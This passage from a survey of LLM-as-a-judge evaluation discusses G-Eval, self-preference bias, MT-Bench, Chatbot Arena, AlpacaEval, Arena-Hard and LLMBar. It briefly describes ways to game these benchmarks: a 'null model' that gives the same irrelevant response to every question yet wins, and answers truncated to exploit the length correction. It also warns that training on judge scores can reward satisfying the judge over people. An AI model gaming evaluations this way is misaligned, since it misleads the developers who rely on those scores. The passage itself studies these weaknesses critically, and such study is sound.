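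Suppose people rank six summaries from worst to best, and a judge scores them, in that order, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Of the 15 pairs, eight are in the right order and seven are tied, so tau-b is 8/√(15 × 8), or 0.73. Weighting changes the scores to 3.3, 2.8, 2.9, 3.1, 3.8 and 4.1, which breaks all seven ties, four of them correctly. The weighted scores are more useful, because they order 12 pairs correctly instead of eight and do better than chance on the pairs that were tied, but tau-b falls to (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60.

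A test that gives half credit for ties avoids this problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used such a test to compare the weighted average with the most likely score on pairs of chatbot answers. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered four judge models and several kinds of prompt. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. Using the average instead raised accuracy from 84% to 88%, nearly all of it because the average picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that weighted scores usually do better, but the best range of scores to offer varies with the judge and the dataset.

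The evidence for model-written evaluation steps is weaker. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, tested them with ChatGPT. On SummEval, the steps improved agreement with human ratings on three qualities and reduced it on fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made no significant difference to agreement on three qualities and reduced it on groundedness. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) added such steps to prompts that already had refined criteria, and the average correlation on SummEval was 0.523 with or without them. Chiang and Lee note that the steps often paraphrase the instructions, which would explain why they add little.

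Asking for an explanation helped ChatGPT much more. The Pearson correlation for coherence was 0.450 with G-Eval's prompt, 0.557 when ChatGPT gave a rating and then explained it, and 0.635 when it analysed the summary first. But Wang and colleagues found that reasoning first made some models less accurate. It reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's weighted scores on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%, because the model settled on one line of reasoning and its score probabilities became more concentrated. The results may conflict because Chiang and Lee averaged ratings from 20 separate answers, which can follow different lines of reasoning, while Wang and colleagues generated only one.

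### What a correlation of 0.5 means

G-Eval-4's Kendall's tau of 0.418 means that it orders about 71% of pairs of summaries the same way people do, ignoring ties. This makes it useful for finding trends in large batches but unreliable for deciding which of two summaries to publish. Noise in the human ratings probably explains only part of the disagreement, since Narayanan estimated that a perfect evaluator could reach 0.89 on the experts' coherence ratings.

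Averaging makes G-Eval better at comparing systems. *Fusion-Eval* (2023) used G-Eval-4's published scores to calculate Kendall's tau for the 16 SummEval systems: 0.733 for coherence, 0.583 for consistency, 0.778 for fluency and 0.883 for relevance. A tau of 0.883 means that about 94% of pairs of systems are in the right order. For consistency, ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, did almost as well, with 0.55.

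These results also depend on which systems are evaluated. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) measured how well ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ratings for each summarisation system separately. For consistency, the correlation differed by up to 0.5 between systems. A judge with a good average correlation can therefore still rate some systems' summaries inaccurately, possibly including those of a new system.

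A correlation also doesn't show that the scores are accurate as absolute grades. If a judge rated every summary one point too high, the correlation would not change. A developer who wants to reject summaries that score below 3.5 needs to check that threshold against human labels.

### Results with other backends

G-Eval's published results are hard to reproduce exactly. When Chiang and Lee recalculated the SummEval correlations from the code and GPT-4 answers that Liu and colleagues had released, Kendall's tau differed by at most 0.006 for three qualities but fell from 0.433 to 0.409 for relevance. They also found that the released fluency prompt used a scale from 1 to 3, while the human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 and quite different criteria.

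G-Eval can also be sensitive to temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers less varied when lowered. With ChatGPT as the backend, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the correlation for relevance from 0.403 to 0.263. The change had much less effect on the prompts that asked for explanations.

Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, reran G-Eval on SummEval with two newer open models. These are their Spearman correlations beside the original ones:

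| Backend | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Gemma came close to GPT-4 on coherence and relevance and beat it on consistency. Qwen has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma and took about four times as long, but it did worse on every quality. Both failed completely on fluency. The faulty fluency prompt may explain this, since Herserant and Guigue generally reused published code, but they do not isolate the cause.

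Some backend models don't produce valid probabilities for G-Eval to use as weights. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the SummEval prompts on seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They read the probability each model assigned to each of the five scores as the next token after the prompt. The most likely next token was not one of those scores in any of 44,800 cases.

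A missing space causes much of the trouble. G-Eval's prompt ends with "Coherence:", and a model such as Qwen3-4B would normally produce a space before the number, so the five digits together typically had a probability of about 0.00001. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 hides the problem because the resulting score looks normal. Across the seven models and four qualities, the correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63. When Guo and colleagues allowed for the space, agreement improved in 19 of 28 cases and got worse in nine. Sampling whole answers, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, avoids this error. Anyone who reads token probabilities directly should first check which token the model is most likely to produce next.

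Neither rerun included a leading commercial model, so they do not show how well G-Eval would work with one. A newer backend may not help. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) used LLM judges to find problems such as misunderstanding and repetition in conversations, and o4-mini's results correlated more strongly with human evaluation than those of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4. The prompt can matter as much as the model. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) compared G-Eval with another prompt for rating summaries of opinions. With both prompts running on GPT-3.5, the other prompt did better on all four qualities in one dataset and on three of seven in another.

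### Self-preference

Liu and colleagues were among the first to examine whether an LLM judge favours text written by language models. They used news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which annotators had compared in an earlier study. G-Eval-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than the human ones, even when annotators preferred the human summary.

This is weak evidence of bias. The annotators' agreement was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, so their preferences are a poor guide to which summary was better. The gaps between scores were also small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4, and GPT-4 was scoring a related model's summaries instead of its own. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models may apply the same criteria for quality when writing and judging. They warn that a developer who used these scores as a training reward could teach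 a model to satisfy the judge's criteria instead of people's.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries over those by people and other models. When the researchers fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own writing, self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with that ability. They also fine-tuned models on other properties of the text, to check that the training itself had not caused the change. This supports a causal link, but it does not prove that models recognise their own writing in ordinary use.

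Familiarity alone may explain why a judge favours its own text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking this self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A judge might therefore favour any text that is predictable to it, including text by similar models. Some studies have found that judges favour models from the same family, or ones that behave similarly.

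The hardest part of measuring self-preference is separating it from quality, because a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. One control is to use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a judge that prefers its own correct answer is not biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge's scores with those of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3), which works only to the extent that those models don't share the judge's biases.

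Even on tasks with checkable answers, a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer to the same question from a model of similar ability. If, for example, a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 37% of the time, self-preference accounts for only three percentage points. If the two models belong to the same family, this method could miss a bias towards that family.

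*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten recent models score their own texts and those of others. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 rated its own texts 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounding factors, but labels naming the author still biased the judges in both directions.

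The simplest remedy is therefore to remove the authors' names from the prompt. Using a judge from a different family than the systems it evaluates should also help, though less if the models behave alike. *Beyond the Surface* found that the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training both affect self-preference, and that changing them can reduce it. The researchers also swapped the order of answers and limited their length to keep position bias and verbosity bias from distorting the measurements.

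A high correlation with human ratings does not rule out any of these biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four LLM judges and found that they differ in what they favour. For example, three preferred longer answers and the fourth did not. The paper recommends measuring these preferences directly and choosing a judge whose biases are acceptable for the task.

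## MT-Bench: agreement between LLM judges and human preferences

G-Eval scores one text at a time, but chatbot developers often want to know which of two answers people would prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made LLM judges a standard tool for this. In its tests, GPT-4 agreed with human experts at least as often as the experts agreed with one another, though the result depends on how ties are handled.

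### The questions and the votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. The researchers then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who picked the better of two answers or called a tie.

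GPT-4 judged the same answers in two ways. In *pairwise comparison*, it compared two answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. To limit position bias, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a tie if the verdicts conflicted. In *single-answer grading*, GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won.

The second source of human labels was Chatbot Arena, a public website that the same group runs. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two models and votes before the site reveals the models' names. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of these votes.

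### Agreement with and without ties

These are the MT-Bench results for the first and second answers in each conversation:

| Who is compared | First, with ties | First, no ties | Second, with ties | Second, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise) and one expert | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and one expert | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
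| Majority of experts and one expert | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The claim of human-level agreement is based mainly on two of these figures. GPT-4 agreed with one randomly chosen expert 85% of the time, and two randomly chosen experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures exclude every comparison in which either verdict was a tie, including the ties that the researchers assigned when GPT-4 gave contradictory verdicts.

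Leaving out ties removes 484 of GPT-4's 1,343 comparisons with experts on first answers. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the expert gave the same verdict in only about a third of the removed cases. Pairs of experts agreed in just over a quarter of theirs. Leaving out ties therefore removes most of the cases that people and GPT-4 find hard to judge. It also raises the agreement expected from guessing.

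Excluding ties can also hide a judge's unreliability, because hard cases where the judge contradicts itself when the answers are swapped are counted as ties. On the Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude-v1 looks almost as good as GPT-4 without ties because only 1,475 of its roughly 3,060 comparisons remained, against 1,944 for GPT-4. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.

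### Comparing a judge with one person

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most popular verdict. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

The majority verdict is therefore a more demanding comparison. It agreed with a single expert 90% of the time when ties were excluded and 81% when they were included, while GPT-4's rates were 85% and 66%. The majority has an unfair advantage because it includes the vote of the expert it is compared with. Even so, the gap with ties included is large enough to suggest that GPT-4 had room to improve.

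The choice of models also made the task easier. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. Agreement would probably be closer to 70% for a developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot.

When GPT-4 disagreed with a person's vote, the researchers also showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This could be because the explanations included points they had missed, or because they deferred to a well-written argument.

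### Preference and correctness

Agreement on preferences is weak evidence that a judge can recognise correct answers. If people and a judge both like detailed, confident answers, they can both prefer a wrong one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the votes in their study combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single choice.

The MT-Bench paper tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten mathematics questions, showing it the two answers to each question in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. One question asked for the total price of some books, which was $280. GPT-4 solved it when asked directly, but as a judge it endorsed an answer of $295 and made an arithmetic error that led to the same total. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6. Generating its solution separately and supplying it as a reference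 reduced them to 3.

MT-Bench scores can also rise without much change in knowledge. After training on about 3,000 selected ChatGPT conversations, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. The training may still have made the model more useful, since a base model often doesn't answer the question at all.

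Later benchmarks such as LLMBar and JudgeBench address this by using answer pairs in which one is objectively better. *JudgeBench* (2024) found that GPT-4o, using the judge prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, chose correctly only 57% of the time. Norman and colleagues found that judges with similar scores on MT-Bench differed widely on JudgeBench.

### Arena's ranking as a gold standard

MT-Bench tests a judge on individual verdicts. Developers of other benchmarks instead check whether the judge's ranking of models matches the one from Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had collected over 240,000 votes and that these agreed well with expert ratings.

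Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}$$

A chatbot whose strength is 0.5 higher than another's should win 62% of their decisive votes. The model estimates all the strengths together, so it can rank two chatbots that have rarely been compared directly.

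### AlpacaEval's correction for length

AlpacaEval is a cheaper substitute for Arena. Each model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline answer, which also comes from GPT-4 Turbo. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The developers originally did not control for answer length because people and the LLM judge had shown similar preferences for long answers.

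This made the benchmark easy to exploit. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers and compared them with its normal answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, it fits

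$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b + \phi\tanh(\Delta) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logistic}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The θ terms represent the models' general quality, $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms how much that difficulty affects each model. Δ is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The tanh function makes additional length matter less and less. Setting the length term to zero gives the corrected probability.

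If the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4 and the length term is 0.6, the original win probability is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was favored only because its answer was longer.

After correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between concise and detailed answers. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is somewhat uncertain because a bootstrap test, which repeats the comparison on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, and because Dubois and colleagues used the same correlation to compare their correction with two others. There is stronger evidence that the correction makes the benchmark harder to exploit.

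The correction also created a new way to cheat. Cutting almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, while leaving its best ones intact, made its failures appear to be caused by short length. The resulting win rate was 25.9% with the correction and 3.7% without it. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### High correlations and neighbouring models

A benchmark can have a correlation of 0.98 and still misorder many close competitors. If it ranked 38 models but swapped first with second, third with fourth, and so on, its Spearman correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.996. AlpacaEval's corrected win rates ran from about 2% to 50%, a range wide enough that most pairs are easy to order. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already raised this objection to tests of summarisation metrics and proposed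 using only the kinds of pairs that researchers need to compare in practice.

Arena-Hard was partly a response to this problem. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 200,000 Arena prompts and had GPT-4 Turbo score them on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. They kept 500 hard prompts across 250 topics. An LLM judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's in both orders, which costs about $20 per model.

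They also proposed measures that take uncertainty into account. *Separability* is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. *Confidence agreement* gives a pair 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate it and agree on the order, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if either can't separate it. These are the results for 20 leading models:

| Benchmark | Spearman | Kendall's tau | Separability | Confidence agreement |
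|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | 0.642 | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected | 0.919 | 0.779 | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.800 | 87.4% | 90.9% |

MT-Bench has nearly as high a Spearman correlation as Arena-Hard but confidently separated fewer than a quarter of the model pairs. AlpacaEval's correlation is lower here than the 0.98 measured on 38 models, as the objection predicts, though the two tests also used different versions of the Arena ranking. The confidence agreement figures for MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are higher than the stated definition allows, because each exceeds the benchmark's own separability. The average probably covers only the pairs that Arena separated, 85.8% of the total.

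Arena-Hard's advertised correlation of 98.6% comes from a different test, which uses only Arena's hard English prompts and adjusts both sets of scores for length and formatting. Arena-Hard's own prompts also come from Arena, which probably helps the rankings match. The correlation also depends on the judge. With the same 500 prompts, the main Spearman correlation was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, but 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.705 with Llama 3 70B. A high correlation therefore validates only that combination of prompts and judge, and a new judge needs to be tested separately.

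*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found similar differences among newer judges. Five of them ranked nine systems using 4,000 comparisons that people had also judged. Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.889 for two judges, 0.667 for two and 0.167 for the fifth, which reversed 15 of the 36 pairs of systems. The two low-cost judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than the two larger Anthropic models.

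### The benchmarks and Arena in 2025 and 2026

MT-Bench now does little to distinguish leading models. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 in 2023. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that 17 published improvements on MT-Bench were all smaller than the benchmark's noise. It also found that, among ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

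All three benchmarks can also be cheated. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every question. It achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval and scores of 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. A benchmark's high correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't rule out such cheating, because the correlation covers only models built to answer the questions.

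Arena-Hard is still used in a second version, with Gemini 2.5 as its official judge. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tested the alternative judge, GPT-4.1, by running it three times on the same answers. The overall score for GPT-4.1 mini varied by only about one point, but that was enough to change its rank among 28 models from 11th in the first run to 7th in the second and 11th in the third. On average, the outcome (win, loss or tie) differed between two runs on 21% of prompts.

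Arena, now called LMArena, had collected over 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the most recent public release, which has about 136,000 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025.

But the top of Arena's ranking can depend on very few votes. In one dataset, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed which version of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model. The Bradley–Terry model gives such losses a low probability, so each one has a large effect on the scores. The two versions were practically tied, so the result is a reason to distrust exact ranks rather than the whole leaderboard.

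Voters' standards can change as well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For 14 pairs that were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher over time. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat, so voters' preferences between models were more stable than their absolute verdicts. A study that counts "both are bad" as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained a judge on Arena votes, could therefore get different agreement figures depending on when people voted.

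Arena votes are still not a test of truth. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that the votes favour answers that seem helpful, and that they only weakly reflect factual correctness, honesty and safety. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues called Arena a "silver standard", partly because internet users may judge surface features more easily than facts.

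## LLMBar: pairs in which the worse answer looks better

Human preferences are a poor standard for testing judges when two answers are equally good. AlpacaFarm, an earlier preference dataset, includes a request for a single yes-or-no question. The two answers are "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" Both follow the instruction, but the dataset labels the first as better, so a judge that picks the second is marked wrong over a matter of taste.

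*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar to avoid this problem. In each of LLMBar's 419 pairs of answers, one answer follows the instruction and the other objectively doesn't. In most pairs, the researchers also tried to make the worse answer look better, for example by making it more detailed or polished. They focused on instruction following because a chatbot can easily learn an engaging tone by imitation, while even the strongest models of the time struggled to do exactly what a user asked.

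### How the researchers made the pairs

| Subset | Pairs | Source of the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | existing preference datasets |
| Neighbor | 134 | a good answer to a similar instruction |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, prompted to write an answer that only seems helpful |
| Manual | 46 | the researchers themselves |

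The natural set comes from AlpacaFarm and a second collection of preferences. The researchers discarded pairs with no objective difference and edited others, so the set is less natural than its name suggests. For example, one instruction asked for the sentence "The trees were covered with snow" to be inverted, which could mean several things. The researchers changed it to ask for a *syntactic* inversion and replaced one of the two wrong answers with a correct one, "Covered with snow were the trees".

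The other four subsets form the adversarial set. For Neighbor, the researchers took an instruction I from a dataset D and searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that was still clearly different:

$$I' = \underset{I'' \in D,\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'') < \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I,I'')$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two instructions' vectors, and ε is a limit that excludes near-duplicates. The better answer was a response to I from LLaMA-7B, a weak model. The worse answer was the dataset's own answer to I′, written by a person or a stronger model, so it tends to be well written but answers the wrong question.

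For example, one instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The most similar other instruction asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The better answer is "96". The worse one explains the method in two sentences and ends with the formula 6s², but never gives the area. A judge that rewards explanation will probably prefer the worse answer.

GPTInst works the same way, except that GPT-4 writes the second instruction, usually by replacing a phrase in the first. GPTOut keeps the original instruction and has GPT-4 write an answer that looks correct but is unhelpful. Even GPT-4 usually failed at this, writing an answer that was either correct or obviously wrong. In one Manual pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer is that there was an independence referendum, while the worse one describes the region and its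 politics at length without mentioning the vote.

The researchers then filtered the candidates to keep the hard ones. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders, which gave eight verdicts per pair. If more than four were correct, the researchers dropped the pair. They checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or removed faulty ones.

### Agreement between experts

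To test the labels, two of the paper's authors who had not curated the data judged the same 80 randomly chosen pairs. They agreed on 94% of the pairs (18 of 20 from the natural set and 57 of 60 from the adversarial set).

Zeng and colleagues contrast this with 63% on MT-Bench, but LLMBar doesn't allow ties, so the fairer comparison is MT-Bench's 81% without them.

### Prompting strategies

The plain prompt gives the judge an instruction and two answers and asks which is better, without an explanation. Zeng and colleagues compared it with several more elaborate prompts:

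- *Rules* tell the judge to put accurate execution of the instruction ahead of qualities such as helpfulness and detail, to penalise answers that contain more or less than the user requested, and to ignore the order of the answers.
- *Reasoning first* has the judge write a short explanation before its verdict.
- *Self-written criteria* are up to three questions that the judge writes about the particular instruction. For a request for three health tips, GPT-4's first question was whether the answer gives exactly three.
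- *A self-written reference* is the judge's own answer to the instruction, which it then uses for comparison.
- *Swap and synthesise* has the judge reason about the pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the judge reads both explanations and makes a final choice.

They also tried ChatEval, an existing method in which several copies of a model discuss the answers in different roles. With rules added, ChatEval scored 78.9% on the adversarial set, lower than the score with the rules alone.

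### GPT-4's results

Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows some of GPT-4's accuracies in per cent. The last column is the simple average of the four adversarial subsets.

| Prompt | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
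| Rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Rules, reasoning first | 94.5 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Rules, swap and synthesise | 94.5 | 77.6 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Rules, criteria | 93.0 | 83.2 | 89.7 | 73.4 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| Rules, reference | 95.5 | 80.6 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Rules, criteria, reference | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

The best combination raised the adversarial average by 9.7 points, and the rules alone account for 7.7 of them. The rules also add the least computation because they need no extra calls to the model. But they include the standard that LLMBar applies, while the plain prompt is only a request to pick the "better" answer, so some of the gain may come from telling GPT-4 what to look for rather than from making it judge more carefully.

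The simple average gives the 47 GPTOut pairs as much weight as the 134 Neighbor pairs. If every adversarial pair counts equally, the best combination raises accuracy from about 71% to 84%.

GPTOut is the only subset where the best combination did worse than the plain prompt, scoring 72.3% against 76.6%. The difference is only four verdicts out of 94, so it could easily be chance. If the effect is real, the self-written criteria may be responsible, since adding them to the rules lowered the score from 77.7% to 73.4%. In one GPTOut pair, the user asks for a nickname, and the worse answer is "Nickname". Criteria that cover only whether the answer provides a nickname would favour that answer.

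Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing an answer lowered its average accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations were often biased even more strongly towards the better-looking answer. Reasoning also lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 from 65.2% to 55.1%, but slightly raised that of ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA 2.

With Swap and synthesise, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders on 96% of adversarial pairs, up from 91%, but its accuracy stayed at about 80%. With the plain prompt, LLaMA 2 gave the same verdict in both orders on 87% of Neighbor pairs, but its accuracy was only 19%.

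### Weaker judges and reward models

Other models did much worse than GPT-4 on the adversarial set, although they were fairly accurate on the natural set:

| Judge | Natural, plain prompt | Adversarial, plain prompt | Adversarial, rules, criteria and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 73.1 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0 | 47.6 | 51.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 77.0 | 32.6 | 43.4 |
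| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 32.0 | 38.9 |

A score far below 50% means that something about the pairs systematically draws the judge to the wrong answer. Falcon scored close to 50% because its verdicts often depended on the order of the answers, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. So Falcon's higher score doesn't show that it was better than LLaMA 2 at recognising good answers.

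Zeng and colleagues also tested two reward models and a similar preference model. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, so a flawed one can reinforce bad answers. On the adversarial set, the three models scored 31.1%, 38.0% and 31.1%. The model that scored 38.0% was trained on human preferences, so human training data did not prevent low scores. Even on the natural set, none scored above 70%.

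GPT-4 did about as well scoring each answer separately as comparing the two directly. When it rated answers from 0 to 9, its adversarial average was 74.0% with the plain prompt and 82.4% with the best combination. ChatGPT was less suited to separate scoring because it gave both answers the same score on 41% to 62% of pairs, depending on the subset and prompt.

Judges that differ greatly on LLMBar can look similar on older benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues ran the plain and best prompts on MT-Bench and two other preference datasets, and found much smaller differences between models and between prompts than on LLMBar. This makes LLMBar more useful for choosing a judge, at least for instruction following.

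### Exact requirements and unusual arithmetic

A separate experiment tested judges on instructions that a strong model might be able to follow but still fail to check. One set of pairs added a precise requirement, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter f, that only the worse-written answer met. GPT-4's accuracy was 46.6% with the rules and 55.6% with the best combination. Developers would do better to check such requirements with a simple program.

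Another set asked for sums in base 9. There, 75 + 48 is 134; the last digit is 4 because 5 + 8 makes one nine and four units. The worse answer claims to use base 9 but adds in base 10 and gets 123. GPT-4 chose correctly 21.3% of the time with the rules, but 93.5% when it also wrote criteria and its own solution before choosing.

### Problems with the design

ChatGPT's score is hard to interpret because the filter kept only pairs on which at most half of the ChatGPT judges' eight verdicts were right. Their average before the final edits therefore could not exceed 50%, whatever the reason for their mistakes. ChatGPT had also written the worse answers in GPTInst, so self-preference may have lowered its score there. The filter did not use LLaMA 2 or the reward models, so their results are better evidence that evaluators favor superficial quality.

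In the cube example, LLaMA-7B originally answered 144, and the researchers corrected this to 96 only after the pair had passed the filter. The ChatGPT judges may have been right to prefer a correct formula to a wrong number. Correcting answers after filtering means that some pairs may have passed because the answer meant to be better was bad, not because the other one was deceptive.

GPT-4 wrote the bad answers in GPTOut, which could raise or lower its score on that subset. Zeng and colleagues warn that it may have an unfair advantage there, but self-preference could also make it choose its own bad answers. The results don't show whether either effect occurred. GPTOut was GPT-4's weakest subset with the best combination of prompts, but it was also the weakest for PaLM 2, which did not write the answers.

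The researchers also decided which answers were objectively better, and some of their choices are debatable. One instruction asks what "smaller fish to fry" means. The preferred answer says it means putting smaller tasks first, while the rejected one explains "bigger fish to fry". Only "bigger fish to fry" is a common idiom, so some users would probably find the rejected answer more useful.

The expert check is too small to show that such cases are rare. With 57 agreements out of 60, the 95% confidence interval for agreement on the adversarial set runs from about 86% to 98%. The experts were also on the same team as the curators and may have shared their idea of what counts as following an instruction.

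This figure measures how often the experts agreed with each other rather than with the gold labels, so it also isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's accuracy, though the paper presents it as the human level. If each expert were right about 97% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would agree about 95% of the time. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts would then be slightly larger than it looks. But two experts can also agree on an answer that is wrong according to the gold label.

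### More direct tests of superficial quality

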